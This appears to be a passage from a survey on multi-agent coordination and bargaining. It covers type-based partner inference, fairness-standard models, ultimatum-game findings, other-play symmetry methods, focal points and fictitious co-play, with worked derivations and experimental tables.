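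In bargaining, a designer who chooses a prior over partner types is already influencing how the players divide the gains. One prior favoured types against which the agent could earn a lot, and it raised the agent's payoffs. Another favoured types that would do well for themselves when the agent played its best response, and it raised the partner's payoffs as well as the sum and product of the two players' payoffs. In a common-payoff game, these two priors would be identical.

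If both players in the concert game use the type-based method with even priors, they can miscoordinate forever. Suppose player 1 opens with B and player 2 with S. Each concludes that the other is probably committed to the concert it just chose, so each switches, and they mismatch again with S and B. Each has now seen the other play B once and S once, which returns its beliefs to even odds, so the cycle repeats and both players earn 0 in every round.

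Suppose player 1 starts 80% confident that player 2 is a utilitarian. After the first mismatch, its belief in the egalitarian type rises only to 0.69, just too low to make S the better choice. It plays B again, player 2 gives way, and they stay at Bach. Player 1's overconfidence wins it 4 per round. But if player 2 is equally confident that player 1 is an egalitarian, neither gives way in the second round, and they soon end up mismatching forever, as before.

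### When the true type is missing

The two players fail to coordinate because neither has a type for a partner that adapts. Albrecht and colleagues give a similar example in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*. An agent must choose the same action as a partner who alternates between left and right, starting with left. The agent's only hypothesis is that the partner alternates starting with right, so it always picks the wrong action while expecting to succeed.

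HBA can succeed even when its types are wrong. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy tested it in a game in which three players gather food, some of it too heavy for one player. None of HBA's types was correct, but they were close enough to predict where the other players would go, and HBA was more than twice as efficient as three rival learning algorithms. The theorems in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* describe how wrong a type list can be while still letting the agent complete a task, but they do not cover how players divide a surplus.

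An agent can't discover a missing type from its posterior, because the posterior only compares types the agent already considers. Albrecht and colleagues therefore add a statistical test, in which the agent simulates the moves its hypothesis would produce and checks whether the real moves look unusual compared with them. In the deadlock above, player 2 chooses S in only five of the first ten rounds. The probability that an egalitarian with a 10% error rate would choose S five or fewer times in ten rounds is 0.0016. Once the agent has rejected its hypotheses, it can try new types or fall back on a safe strategy.

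Human partners may also change types during play. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy had 186 visitors to a science exhibition play 20 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against HBA and 20 against a rival algorithm. By HBA's estimate, people changed their behaviour about every five rounds. The product formula handles such changes badly because it permanently rules out any type that gave zero probability to even one observed move. HBA instead added up the probabilities and gave recent moves more weight. This lets it follow changes, but its belief in the correct type may never reach 1. With an unweighted sum, for example, belief in a steady egalitarian in the concert game would level off at 0.82.

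HBA earned about as much as its rival in this experiment, but cooperated more. In over 28% of its games, both players cooperated in at least half of the last ten rounds, which never happened with the rival. HBA can therefore work with people whose interests partly conflict with its own, though players in the Prisoner's Dilemma can't disagree about which cooperative outcome is fair.

Types can also be too broad. *Controlling Type Confounding in Ad Hoc Teamwork with Instance-wise Teammate Feedback Rectification* (Xing, Gu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a pet boarder who tries two ways of caring for cats. The first pleases 600 of 1,000 owners and the second pleases 500 of 1,000, yet the second works better for kittens and adult cats separately. This can happen if the boarder mostly used the first method on cats that were easier to please. Collecting more data in the same way would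 not help. Similarly, a firm might find that tough offers work well on "egalitarians" because its negotiators mostly made such offers to people they already knew would yield.

### Turning fairness standards into types

A type for bargaining needs at least a fairness standard, a set of payoffs and a rule for when to yield. For human partners, a common starting point is the inequity-aversion utility that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999. If a player receives x and the other player receives y, its utility is

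U(x, y) = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0)

The number α measures how much the player dislikes being behind, and β how much it dislikes being ahead. A player with α = β = 0 cares only about its own payoff. Each pair (α, β) is a possible type.

The ultimatum game can narrow down these numbers. One player, the proposer, offers to split a sum of money, say $20. If the responder accepts, they divide the money that way, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who is offered less than half gets x − α(20 − 2x) from accepting and 0 from refusing, so it accepts only if

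α ≤ x / (20 − 2x)

If the responder accepts $8, α is at most 2. If it then rejects $6, α is at least 0.75. If it also accepts $7, the upper limit falls to about 1.17.

Real people are less consistent, so researchers usually assume that the chance of acceptance rises smoothly with U. A common formula is

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/τ))

where a larger τ means more random choices. With τ = 2, a responder with α = 0.5 rejects $6 about 27% of the time, and one with α = 2 does so about 99% of the time. Starting from even odds, one rejection raises the probability of the higher α to 0.79, and a second raises it to 0.93.

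These responses provide almost no information about β, because a responder with any β below 1 accepts every offer above half. To learn β, the agent has to see what its partner offers as proposer. A proposer with β above 1/2 offers half willingly, but a selfish proposer may also offer half if it fears rejection. Removing the responder's right to refuse would distinguish the two, because the selfish proposer would then keep everything.

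The formula also leaves out some possible causes of rejection. *Fairness Norms and Theory of Mind in an Ultimatum Game* reports that almost half of adults reject offers of 20% or less from a person, but adults normally accept equally low offers from a random device. The payoffs are the same in both cases, so α alone can't explain the difference. Priors also need to fit the people involved. *Learning to Reach Agreement in a Continuous Ultimatum Game* (de Jong, Uyttendaele and Tuyls, 2014) reports that offers and minimum acceptable amounts range from 10% to as much as 70% of the total, depending on the stakes and the culture.

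### People's standards move with experience

In *Computational Substrates of Norms and Their Violations during Social Exchange*, Xiang, Lohrenz and Montague gave 127 people 60 ultimatum offers each, supposedly from a new partner every time. The first 30 offers averaged $4 out of $20 for some people and $12 for others. The remaining offers averaged $8 for both groups, but the groups rejected identical offers at different rates.

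The researchers modelled each person as a Bayesian learner who starts out expecting an offer of $10 and gives that expectation the weight of four observed offers. After 30 offers averaging $4, the expectation is (4 × 10 + 30 × 4) / 34 = $4.71. After 30 offers averaging $12, it is $11.76. Their utility formula resembles Fehr and Schmidt's but compares the offer with this expectation instead of the other player's share. An $8 offer would therefore please people used to the low offers and disappoint those used to the high ones. The more an offer exceeded the model's expectation, the better people said they felt about it, with a correlation of 0.62.

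*How do children adapt their fairness norm?* (Morasse, Beauchamp and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar effect in 30 children aged 7 to 11, who rejected fewer medium offers after a run of low ones. A negotiating agent should therefore not assume that a person's standard is fixed, particularly since the agent's own offers may help shift it. However, both experiments presented every offer as coming from a new partner, so they show how people learn what is normal in a group. People may react differently to repeated low offers from one partner.

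### Inferring norms that everyone shares

An agent can learn faster if it assumes that everyone around it follows the same norms. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) built such agents for a simulated world with apple orchards, private territories and a river that gradually becomes polluted. Possible norms include a ban on taking apples from another agent's territory and a duty for cleaners to clean the river once it is more than 30% polluted.

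The agents update their beliefs about a set of norms N much as HBA does about types:

P(N | history, new actions) ∝ P(N | history) × π(everyone else's new actions | N)

Actions against self-interest are especially informative about norms. If an agent leaves its apples to clean a river, a norm may explain why. An observer who assumes that all agents follow the same norms can combine evidence from the whole population. Oldenburg and Tan's agents needed orders of magnitude less experience than agents that learn norms from punishments by trial and error. Groups that began with different beliefs could also converge on shared norms.

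The model also assumes that everyone else already knows the norms with certainty, which Oldenburg and Tan acknowledge may be inaccurate. When people disagree about norms, they violate the more basic assumption that there is one set of norms to find. Suppose a newcomer to the concert game watches 20 people play as player 2, and 12 choose S while 8 choose B. If it starts with even odds and assumes one shared standard with 10% error, the odds in favour of "everyone is egalitarian" are 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1. It then expects the next person to choose S 90% of the time, although only 60% of those it watched did. Keeping separate beliefs about each person would avoid this mistake, but the agent would then learn less from one partner about the next.

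### A partner that pretends

So far, the partner's moves have reflected its standard. Suppose player 2 may also be a pretender. A pretender cares only about its own payoff and would accept Bach if player 1 insisted, but it plays S 90% of the time, as an egalitarian does, so that player 1 takes it for one.

With a prior of 50% utilitarian, 25% egalitarian and 25% pretender, two S moves change the probabilities to 1.2%, 49.4% and 49.4%. After a hundred S moves, the probability of the utilitarian type is close to zero, and the other two are still equally likely. Both of those types gave the same probability to every move, so each update multiplies their probabilities by the same number. Statisticians call this an identification problem, meaning that two hypotheses predict the same data and no amount of that data can distinguish them.

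The two types differ in how they would respond if player 1 kept choosing B. Player 1 gives way after the first S, so it never sees that response. Its predictions are accurate, as the theorem guarantees, but it earns 2 per round when its partner would have let it earn 4 if it had persisted.

Albrecht and colleagues describe a related case with two types of partner. Both cooperate for as long as the agent does. If the agent defects, one type retaliates forever with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.5. An agent that always cooperates predicts its partner perfectly but never learns which type it has met. It could gather evidence only by defecting, which might end cooperation for good.

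A partner with the same payoff as the agent has no reason to mislead it, because any false belief that leads the agent to a worse response lowers both payoffs equally. If both players got 4 for choosing Bach together and 2 for choosing Stravinsky together, a partner that steered the agent toward Stravinsky would halve its own payoff. Partners in common-payoff games may still be hard to identify, but only because some of them happen to behave alike.

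In bargaining, a partner can profit from creating the same false belief. Over 20 rounds against the type-based agent, ignoring errors, a player 2 that accepts Bach from the start earns 20. One that insists on Stravinsky earns nothing in the first round and 2 in each of the next 19, for a total of 38. The faster the agent learns and adapts, the less player 2 loses by pretending. Designers could make the agent give less weight to S moves, but sincere egalitarians would then also have a harder time reaching a deal.

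### Ways to expose a pretender

The simplest fix is to add pretenders to the type list. The agent can then consider holding out for Bach, because its planning includes the possibility that the partner will yield. But as long as pretenders make the same moves as the types they imitate, the agent's belief about which one it faces depends entirely on the prior, which has to come from another source, such as records of how earlier partners responded to pressure. The list also grows quickly, because pretenders can differ in how long they hold out and in what they believe about the agent (see "Machine theory of mind: predicting what a partner will accept").

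Costly signals are more promising because they can separate sincere partners from pretenders if pretenders lose more by sending them. Suppose an egalitarian player 2 has α = 1/2 in the Fehr-Schmidt formula. Its utility from Bach is then 1 − 3 × 1/2 = −0.5, so it prefers a mismatch. A pretender with α = 0 gives up the 1 it would get from Bach in every mismatched round. If it holds out for n of 20 rounds before the agent gives way, it earns 2 × (20 − n), compared with 20 for accepting Bach at once. It therefore gains from pretending only if n is below 10.

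An agent known to hold out for ten rounds would remove its partners' incentive to fake a fairness standard, but it would lose half of its potential earnings against a sincere egalitarian. "Fictitious co-play: training against a population of bargainers" considers when testing a partner's resolve is worthwhile.

Varying the game can be an easier way to identify a partner's standard. It helps even with honest partners, since two standards that imply the same deal in one game, as Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky do in the concert game, can imply different deals in another. Against a pretender, the most useful change is to swap the roles, so that Bach gives payoffs of (1, 4) and Stravinsky still gives (2, 2). An egalitarian player 2 still chooses Stravinsky, although Bach would now give it twice the payoff.

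The pretender must give up 2 in each swapped game to keep pretending, and gains only 1 in each original game, so pretending is a net loss if the two versions are equally common. If it instead chooses Bach in the swapped game, it reveals that its standard is not impartial, because an impartial standard that selects Stravinsky in one version also selects it in the other. The test is weaker if swapped games are rare, since a patient pretender can then recover an occasional loss over many original games. The test also cannot be used on a program that always plays the same role, such as one that negotiates only for tenants.

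## Other-play: choosing an agreement by symmetry

An agent that infers its partner's type has to learn from the partner's moves, and the partner can choose those moves to mislead it. Other-play, a training method that Hu and colleagues proposed for zero-shot coordination, avoids this problem by fixing the agent's policy before the players meet. It steers agents away from choices that a stranger could not work out from the game's structure. This works well when the players share a payoff. In bargaining, the designer must first decide which players, options and payoffs are interchangeable, and that decision can determine who gets the better deal.

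### How other-play works

A symmetry of a game is a relabelling that leaves its rules and payoffs unchanged. In the lever game, the nine levers worth 1 point are interchangeable with one another but not with the lever worth 0.9.

Ordinary self-play looks for the pair of policies (π₁, π₂) with the highest score J(π₁, π₂). Other-play relabels the partner's policy first:

choose (π₁, π₂) to maximise the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all symmetries φ

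Each agent trains on its own randomly relabelled copy of the game, with new labels in every episode. Two agents can't settle on "the third lever", because one agent's third lever may be its partner's seventh.

If a pair settles on one of the nine equal levers, relabelling moves the partner's choice to each of the nine equally often, so the pair matches only one time in nine. Relabelling never moves the 0.9 lever, so other-play selects it, and would do so even if that lever paid only 0.12. The method accepts less than the best possible payoff so that everyone can find the same choice.

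Hu and colleagues tested the method in Hanabi, where the five card colours are interchangeable and can be relabelled in 120 ways. The table shows average scores out of 25. The "extra task" required agents to predict which of their own cards they could play or discard.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Baseline with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
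| Baseline with extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Baseline with extra task and other-play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

They also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with each type of agent. The members averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. These results are now mainly of historical interest, since Forkel and colleagues later got better cross-play results using a standard algorithm.

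Other-play removes only the arbitrary choices that the designer's list of symmetries covers. One of the agents that still failed in cross-play used a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Relabelling the colours doesn't change this convention, because its meaning doesn't depend on which colour the agent names.

### When symmetry leaves a tie

Treutlein and colleagues formalized the idea as a problem called label-free coordination. Each designer receives a copy of the same game with shuffled names, trains a team on it and keeps one agent. These agents then play together. Hu and colleagues had assumed that other-play has a single best answer in such a game, but Treutlein and colleagues found a game with two.

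In the two-stage lever game, two players choose between two identical levers twice. They get 1 point for matching and lose 1 point for differing, and they see each other's first choice before making the second. In the first round, they can only guess. If they match, they can both repeat their choice or both switch, and other-play rates the two rules equally. A pair that uses the same rule averages a total of 0.5 points. If one agent repeats and the other switches, the pair always fails after a successful first round and averages −0.5. Ties like this may partly explain why the baseline with other-play still scored more than 8 points lower in cross-play than in self-play in Hanabi.

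A tie-breaking function solves the formal problem. Each designer trains several teams and keeps the one that a shared ranking places highest. In the experiments, the ranking came from a randomly generated neural network with a fixed random seed, and each designer chose among up to 32 teams. Treutlein and colleagues proved that other-play with tie-breaking is optimal for label-free coordination, but they consider it unsatisfactory because sharing a random seed is the kind of arbitrary advance agreement that zero-shot coordination was meant to avoid. They suggest that designers should be able to share general ideas, but no seeds, parameters or code.

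Researchers can also disagree about which relabellings to allow. If the two-stage game has ten levers, the only best rule under other-play after a match is to repeat the matched lever, because the players have no way to agree on one of the other nine. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's general 1988 theory of equilibrium selection allows more symmetries. When Treutlein and colleagues applied it to this game, players had to choose at random even after a match, because the levers' names could change between rounds. Players with a shared payoff can settle this disagreement by using whichever approach scores higher. In bargaining, however, one set of symmetries may be better for player 1 and another for player 2.

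### Worked derivation: a symmetric bargaining game

The literature on other-play covers only games with shared payoffs, so the calculations here extend the method to games it was not designed for. The simplest case is the symmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky in Stastny and colleagues. The payoffs are (3, 2) if both players choose Bach and (2, 3) if both choose Stravinsky, and both get 0 if their choices differ.

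Swapping the concerts and the players together is a symmetry, but swapping only the concerts is not, because it changes which player does better. The original form of other-play relabels states, actions and observations but not players, so this game requires the broader version that Treutlein and colleagues developed.

Under this symmetry, both players must choose their own favourite concert with the same probability, q. They match on Bach with probability q(1 − q) and on Stravinsky with the same probability, so each expects

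3q(1 − q) + 2q(1 − q) = 5q(1 − q)

The best value of q is 1/2, which gives each player 1.25. This is less than the 2 that either player would get by accepting the other's favourite.

Other-play is also unstable, so a firm could recommend it to everyone and still have a reason not to use it. If player 2 chooses at random, player 1 can always choose Bach and get 3 × 1/2 = 1.5, while player 2's payoff falls to 1. If both players always choose their own favorite, they never match and both get 0. The only symmetric equilibrium has q = 3/5 and gives each player 1.2.

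*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) proves that this can't happen when the payoff is shared. If no small change that keeps the players' strategies symmetric improves the result, then no player can gain by deviating alone, even by a large change. In one example, two self-driving taxis each choose between a group of passengers going home and a group going to work. The payoff is 2 if they serve different groups and 1 if they serve the same group. The best symmetric strategy is for each taxi to toss its own coin, for an average of 1.5. Neither taxi can improve on this alone, because the other's coin makes both choices equally good.

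The concert game shows why sharing the payoff matters. At q = 1/2, a small increase in player 1's chance of choosing Bach raises player 1's payoff by half that amount, and an equal increase in player 2's chance of choosing Stravinsky lowers it by the same amount. The two effects cancel when both players shift together, so q = 1/2 is the best symmetric choice even though each player wants to move away from it. With a shared payoff, a shift that helps one player helps both, so the effects would add up, and a point where one player could gain by shifting could not be the best symmetric choice. For example, if every match paid both players 2.5, choosing at random and insisting on one concert would each pay 1.25 against a partner who chooses at random.

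The proof covers symmetries that swap players but keep the names of their actions, and Emmons and colleagues only conjecture that it extends to symmetries that rename actions. The proof still applies to the concert game, because the actions there could be called "my favourite" and "my partner's favourite". They also prove that the result is robust to small departures from a shared payoff. For example, if the concerts paid (2.6, 2.4) and (2.4, 2.6), the gain from insisting would be 0.05 instead of 0.25.

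### Coins, compromises and ties

A shared fair coin gives each player an expected payoff of 2.5 in the symmetric game, and neither player gains by ignoring it. This works only if both players read the coin the same way. If they have no labels in common, one may take heads to mean Bach while the other takes it to mean Stravinsky. Swapping heads and tails is then another symmetry that other-play averages over, and the expected payoff falls back to 1.25.

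Without a coin, other-play can select a poor compromise. Suppose a third concert, Mozart, gives each player 1.5 if both choose it. The symmetry that swaps Bach and Stravinsky leaves Mozart in place, just as relabelling leaves the 0.9 lever in place. Other-play selects Mozart because 1.5 is more than 1.25. This choice is stable, but both players would be better off going together to either of the other concerts.

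In repeated play, the players can create their own signal by choosing at random until they match. They then face the same tie as in the two-stage lever game. If they match on Bach, they can either repeat it or switch to Stravinsky. Each player expects the same payoff from either rule before the first match, but not after it. Over the matched round and the next, repeating Bach gives player 1 a total of 6 and player 2 a total of 4, while switching gives each of them 5.

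Treutlein and colleagues suggest that a natural preference for simplicity could justify repeating. Among teammates, this is a harmless way to break the tie, but in bargaining it favours whoever was lucky first, and an egalitarian would switch. In another of their examples, a lever game in which one agent has an extra task, the best policies under other-play pick one agent to change levers after a failure. They regard the choice of agent as arbitrary, but in bargaining it determines who gives way.

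### Worked derivation: the asymmetric game

Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky has payoffs of (4, 1) at one concert and (2, 2) at the other. Swapping the players and concerts would turn (4, 1) into (1, 4), which is not one of the payoffs, so the game has no symmetry except the trivial one. Other-play is then the same as self-play and selects the concert that maximizes the designer's welfare function. If that function is the Nash product and the players cannot choose by a shared coin flip, the two concerts tie, and separately trained agents may choose different ones.

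This assumes that player 1's points and player 2's points measure the same thing. If they don't, multiplying one player's payoffs by a positive number only changes the units, like converting dollars to euros. Halving player 1's payoffs gives (2, 1) and (1, 2), so swapping both the players and the concerts is now a symmetry. A fair coin flip between the concerts is unchanged by this swap and gives each player 1.5 on average in the new units. In the old units that is (3, 1.5), the Nash deal.

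The rescaling works because each player values its favourite concert exactly twice as much as the other. If the payoffs for Bach were (5, 1), player 1 would value it 2.5 times as much as Stravinsky, and no change of units would make the game symmetric. The Nash solution would still choose Bach with probability two thirds, but deriving it would require Nash's other axioms as well as symmetry.

Emmons and colleagues describe another source of symmetry, which they call the veil of ignorance after the philosopher John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi. If designers must write a plan before they know which role their agent will have, and every role is equally likely, the designers are in identical positions even when the roles differ. In the asymmetric game, a firm equally likely to be player 1 or player 2 expects (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 from Bach and 2 from Stravinsky, so a common plan should choose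 Bach. A firm that cared only about its worst possible role would choose Stravinsky, which guarantees 2.

| What the designer treats as interchangeable | What the designer maximises | Deal | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Sum of payoffs | Bach | (4, 1) |
| Nothing | Payoff of the worse-off player | Stravinsky | (2, 2) |
| Players and concerts, after rescaling | Either player's rescaled payoff | Fair coin | (3, 1.5) |
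| Roles, before the firms know them | Average payoff across roles | Bach | (4, 1) |

Two firms could both use other-play and still fail to coordinate. Suppose player 1's firm maximises the sum of raw payoffs and always chooses Bach, while player 2's firm rescales the payoffs and follows the coin. They match half the time, for average payoffs of (2, 0.5). Both would do better if either firm adopted the other's approach.

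People do not agree on a scale either. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, review experiments by the economist Alvin Roth and his colleagues in which two people divided 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its owner a 1% chance of winning their own prize, and the two prizes could differ. The Nash solution is 50 tickets each, whatever the prizes are worth. People often chose this split when each knew only their own prize. When both players knew both prizes, they often agreed to equalise expected winnings instead. With prizes of $20 and $5, for example, the first player would get 20 tickets and the second 80, so each would have expected winnings of $4.

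In a later version, the experimenters varied who knew both prizes. Agreements moved toward equal expected winnings when the player with the smaller prize knew both, and stayed near 50:50 otherwise. A negotiating agent that had correctly learned how people divide tickets in one of these conditions would therefore make the wrong offer in another, even though the prizes and rules were the same.

### When the firms see different payoffs

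A small error in estimated payoffs can hide an exact symmetry. Suppose one firm estimates the payoffs of the symmetric game correctly as (3, 2) and (2, 3), while the other estimates them as (3.1, 2) and (2, 3). The first firm sees a symmetric game and follows the coin. The second sees no symmetry and, if it maximises the sum of payoffs, always chooses Bach, so the two firms mismatch half the time.

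*Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* (Anwar, Pandian and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem for players with a shared payoff. Standard zero-shot coordination assumes that the game is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. In the noisy version, each agent sees its own distorted copy of the game. The agents otherwise know only what kinds of games are likely and how large the distortions tend to be.

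They showed that designers can convert this into a standard coordination problem by building a larger game. Its hidden state includes the true game, and each agent privately observes its own distorted copy. Existing methods, including other-play, can then train agents to act on their own copy while allowing for the possibility that their partner saw a different one.

One test used three levers with random rewards averaging 5 points and a penalty of 2 for a mismatch. Agents played for 16 rounds and could see each other's previous choices. Agents trained for one level of noise worked well with partners that had the same level, but failed to take advantage of a partner's more accurate information. Training with many levels of noise fixed this. After this training, a pair in which one agent saw the exact rewards and the other saw very noisy ones did about as well as a pair that both saw the exact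 rewards. Training only one of the agents in this way did not help significantly.

The less informed agent succeeds by following the better informed one, which is safe because both want the same lever. In bargaining, each side usually knows its own payoffs best and can gain by misrepresenting them, just as it can by faking a fairness standard. The conversion to a larger game could represent private payoffs too, but the designers would still have to agree on what the agents should maximise, and the agents would have less reason to trust what they infer from each other's choices.

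### A selection rule based on square roots

Designers could perhaps avoid choosing a fairness standard by starting both players from completely random play and accepting whatever outcome the game leads to from there. Dong and Zhang (2026) analyse such a procedure in *Logarithmic Tracing and Equilibrium Selection in Asymmetric Coordination Games*. Their result applies to games, such as the asymmetric concert game, in which matching on any action gives every player a positive payoff and failing to match gives zero.

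In their procedure, each player maximises

λ × expected payoff + sum of the logarithms of its action probabilities

The second term rewards players for keeping some probability on every action. When λ is 0, payoffs don't matter, and everyone chooses uniformly at random. As payoffs gain weight, the procedure follows the connected path of equilibria that starts from this uniform choice. With two players, the path leads to the action with the largest sum of the square roots of their payoffs, provided no other action ties with it.

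The sum is √4 + √1 = 3 for Bach and √2 + √2 ≈ 2.83 for Stravinsky, so the procedure selects Bach, as a utilitarian would. But if Stravinsky's payoffs were (2.4, 2.4), its square-root sum would be about 3.10 and the procedure would select it, even though Bach would still have the larger total payoff.

The square-root rule thus acts as a fairness standard that gives more weight to equality than the utilitarian sum does. Its choice also depends on the units of each player's payoffs. Halving player 1's payoffs gives both concerts a sum of √2 + 1, and the theorem does not apply to ties. Cutting those payoffs by more than half makes the procedure select Stravinsky. A designer who thinks the two players' payoffs have no common scale has no reason to prefer one of these answers to another.

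There is a suggestive but limited resemblance to training with a bonus for randomness, which Forkel and colleagues used in Hanabi. Dong and Zhang rely on the logarithmic form and do not extend their rule to logit response, the choice rule that follows from the more usual entropy bonus. They also give a three-player example in which the square-root rule picks the wrong action.

### What people do when symmetry is no help

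People often coordinate by using the labels that other-play ignores. The economist Thomas Schelling used the term "focal point" for a choice that stands out to everyone. If two people have to choose the same side of a coin, each will usually expect the other to choose heads. Schelling thought that focal points could also settle bargaining, because a player who dislikes the obvious deal may still accept it rather than get no deal.

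In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) asked pairs of participants to choose the same Chicago skyscraper without communicating. The options were the famous Sears Tower and the little-known AT&T Building, and the payoffs were hypothetical. When both players would get $100 for matching at either building, 90% chose the Sears Tower. When one player would get an extra dollar at one building and the other player would get it at the other building, only about 60% did.

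They then ran a version with real money and the labels X and Y, where X was more prominent. Crawford (2008), in *Modeling Behavior in Novel Strategic Situations via Level-k Thinking*, reports the choices by role. The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen player 1 and player 2 would match.

| Payoffs if both choose X | Payoffs if both choose Y | Player 1 chose X | Player 2 chose X | Chance of a match |
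|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5, $5 | $5, $5 | 76% | 76% | 64% |
| $5, $5.10 | $5.10, $5 | 78% | 28% | 38% |
| $5, $6 | $6, $5 | 33% | 61% | 46% |
| $5, $10 | $10, $5 | 36% | 60% | 47% |

A ten-cent difference reduced the chance of a match from 64% to 38%, below the 50% expected if each player had tossed a coin. Most players chose the option that favoured their partner when the difference was ten cents, but the one that favoured themselves when it was $1 or $5, and both patterns led to mismatches.

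Crawford explains this reversal with level-k thinking, a model in which people reason a limited number of steps ahead. Level-0 players act on instinct and lean slightly toward their own favourite. Level-1 players choose the best response to level 0, and level-2 players the best response to level 1. Suppose a level-1 player believes the other person will choose their own favourite with probability 0.52. Giving way then pays 0.52 × $5 = $2.60, and insisting pays 0.48 × $5.10 = $2.45, so the player gives way. If the favourite is worth $6 instead of $5.10, insisting pays $2.88, so the player insists. With 70% of people at level 1 and 30% at level 2, the model comes within about 10 percentage points of the observed choices in all three unequal games.

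Higher stakes do not seem to solve the problem. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) ran similar games with payoffs from one tenth to three times the original size. Larger stakes made people more likely to coordinate on the prominent label when the two players' payoffs were equal, but had no effect when they differed.

These experiments asked people to choose between two ready-made divisions, which may have drawn attention to the unequal payoffs. In *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2013), players instead claimed valuable objects from a common stock. The display contained cues that linked objects to players but did not affect the objects' value. These cues were powerful focal points and made the outcomes more efficient. Language models have since played this kind of game, known as the Bargaining Table (see "Machine theory of mind: predicting what a partner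 will accept").

The 2013 result shows that focal points can work even when players' interests conflict, but later work found weaker effects. In *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019), players knew only their own payoffs, which could not help them coordinate. Those payoffs still influenced their choices, and the cues had only small effects on success. Hiding each side's payoffs from the other is therefore unlikely to make a cue work much better.

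Cues about the players' roles can have a strong effect even when a lot is at stake. The review by Isoni and colleagues describes a 1993 experiment by Cooper and colleagues in which each deal gave 600 points to the player it favoured and 200 to the other. The players coordinated on the first player's favourite in 19% of cases. This rose to 63% when the first player could opt out for 100 points each, an option worse than either deal, and to 62% when the first player moved first, even though the second player could not see the move. Both changes made one player stand out without giving either player a better argument about fairness.

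An agent that negotiates with people could use such cues, but it could not count on its partner to follow them. In *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games*, Isoni and Sugden (2025) found that players were more likely to claim nearby discs than distant ones, as the layout suggested. They also found some evidence that players favoured by the layout sometimes did not take the advantage. If the agent and its partner both give way, part of the surplus goes unclaimed.

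## Fictitious co-play: training against a population of bargainers

Other-play avoids arbitrary conventions, whereas fictitious co-play trains one agent with partners that follow many different ones, so that it learns to recognise and follow whichever convention a new partner uses. This works well when the agent loses nothing by following. In bargaining, an agent that has learned to follow will often accept its partner's preferred deal, so the designer's choice of training partners can determine how the players divide the gains.

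### How fictitious co-play works

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, introduced the method for common-payoff games. It has two stages:

1. Train 32 agents in self-play from different random starting points. Save three snapshots of each: before training, when it reaches half its final score, and after training.
2. Freeze all 96 snapshots and train a new agent with partners drawn from them at random.

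The different starting points can lead to different conventions, such as which side to pass on in a corridor. The earlier snapshots represent less skilled partners. Since frozen partners never learn, the new agent must do all the adapting.

The test was a version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and score by delivering soup. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) introduced this test and found that agents trained without human data did very well when paired with copies of themselves but much worse with a model of a human player. Strouse and colleagues had 114 people each play 20 one-minute games with agents trained by different methods. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered the most soup, and people preferred it to every other agent, including one trained with a model of human play.

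When the agent trained with snapshots of weaker partners as well as fully trained ones, its team delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game with a simulated human, compared with 4.7 when it trained only with fully trained partners.

The two-stage recipe remains a standard baseline, and *PopGen* (2026) uses it for every method it compares against. Some newer methods add a way to identify the partner during play, though they still assume a shared score. For example, *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) clusters partners' strategies and keeps updating its estimate of which cluster a new partner belongs to.

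A pool built by self-play can also leave out partners with unusual preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen in which onion soup is the efficient choice, so every self-play partner cooks it. An agent trained with this pool ruins the plans of a person who wants to make tomato soup. A pool of bargainers could similarly leave out one of the fairness standards. For example, a pool made from the LOLA agents that Stastny and colleagues trained in the asymmetric Coin Game would contain almost no utilitarians.

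### Leaders and followers

Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) point out in *ConventionPlay* that fictitious co-play trains an agent to defer even to a poor convention. Every partner in the training pool is a leader, committed to one convention, so the agent learns to be a follower because it never meets a partner that could switch to a better one. Their example is a new chef who joins a kitchen where the others already have a way of dividing the work. The chef can fit in with it or suggest a better one, which will work only if the others are able to change.

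ConventionPlay adds such partners to the pool. It trains agents at three levels:

- **Level 0:** self-play agents that each follow one fixed convention. The designer pairs them all with one another and groups those that score similarly with the same partners, treating each group as a convention.
- **Level 1:** agents that can follow some conventions but not all. Each one trains as a best response to level-0 agents from a limited set of conventions.
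- **Level 2:** the final agent, which trains as a best response to a mix of level-0 and level-1 partners.

The final agent cannot tell at first whether its partner can switch conventions, so it learns to probe. It tries a better convention for a few rounds, keeps it if the partner follows, and otherwise adopts the partner's convention. Sriraman and colleagues tested this in a 20-round game with eight actions, in which players score only by matching and each action has a different value. When the partner always played the least valuable action, most rival methods switched to it within one to three rounds, while ConventionPlay probed for three to six.

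The table compares fictitious co-play with the version of ConventionPlay that groups conventions by spectral clustering. Scores are percentages of the most that any pair could earn in the game, except in the last two columns, where they are percentages of the most that could be earned with each particular partner.

| Partners | Fictitious co-play, score | ConventionPlay, score | Fictitious co-play, share of possible | ConventionPlay, share of possible |
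|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 37.4 | 36.6 | 95.3 | 86.0 |
| Adaptive | 24.0 | 52.6 | 39.3 | 81.1 |

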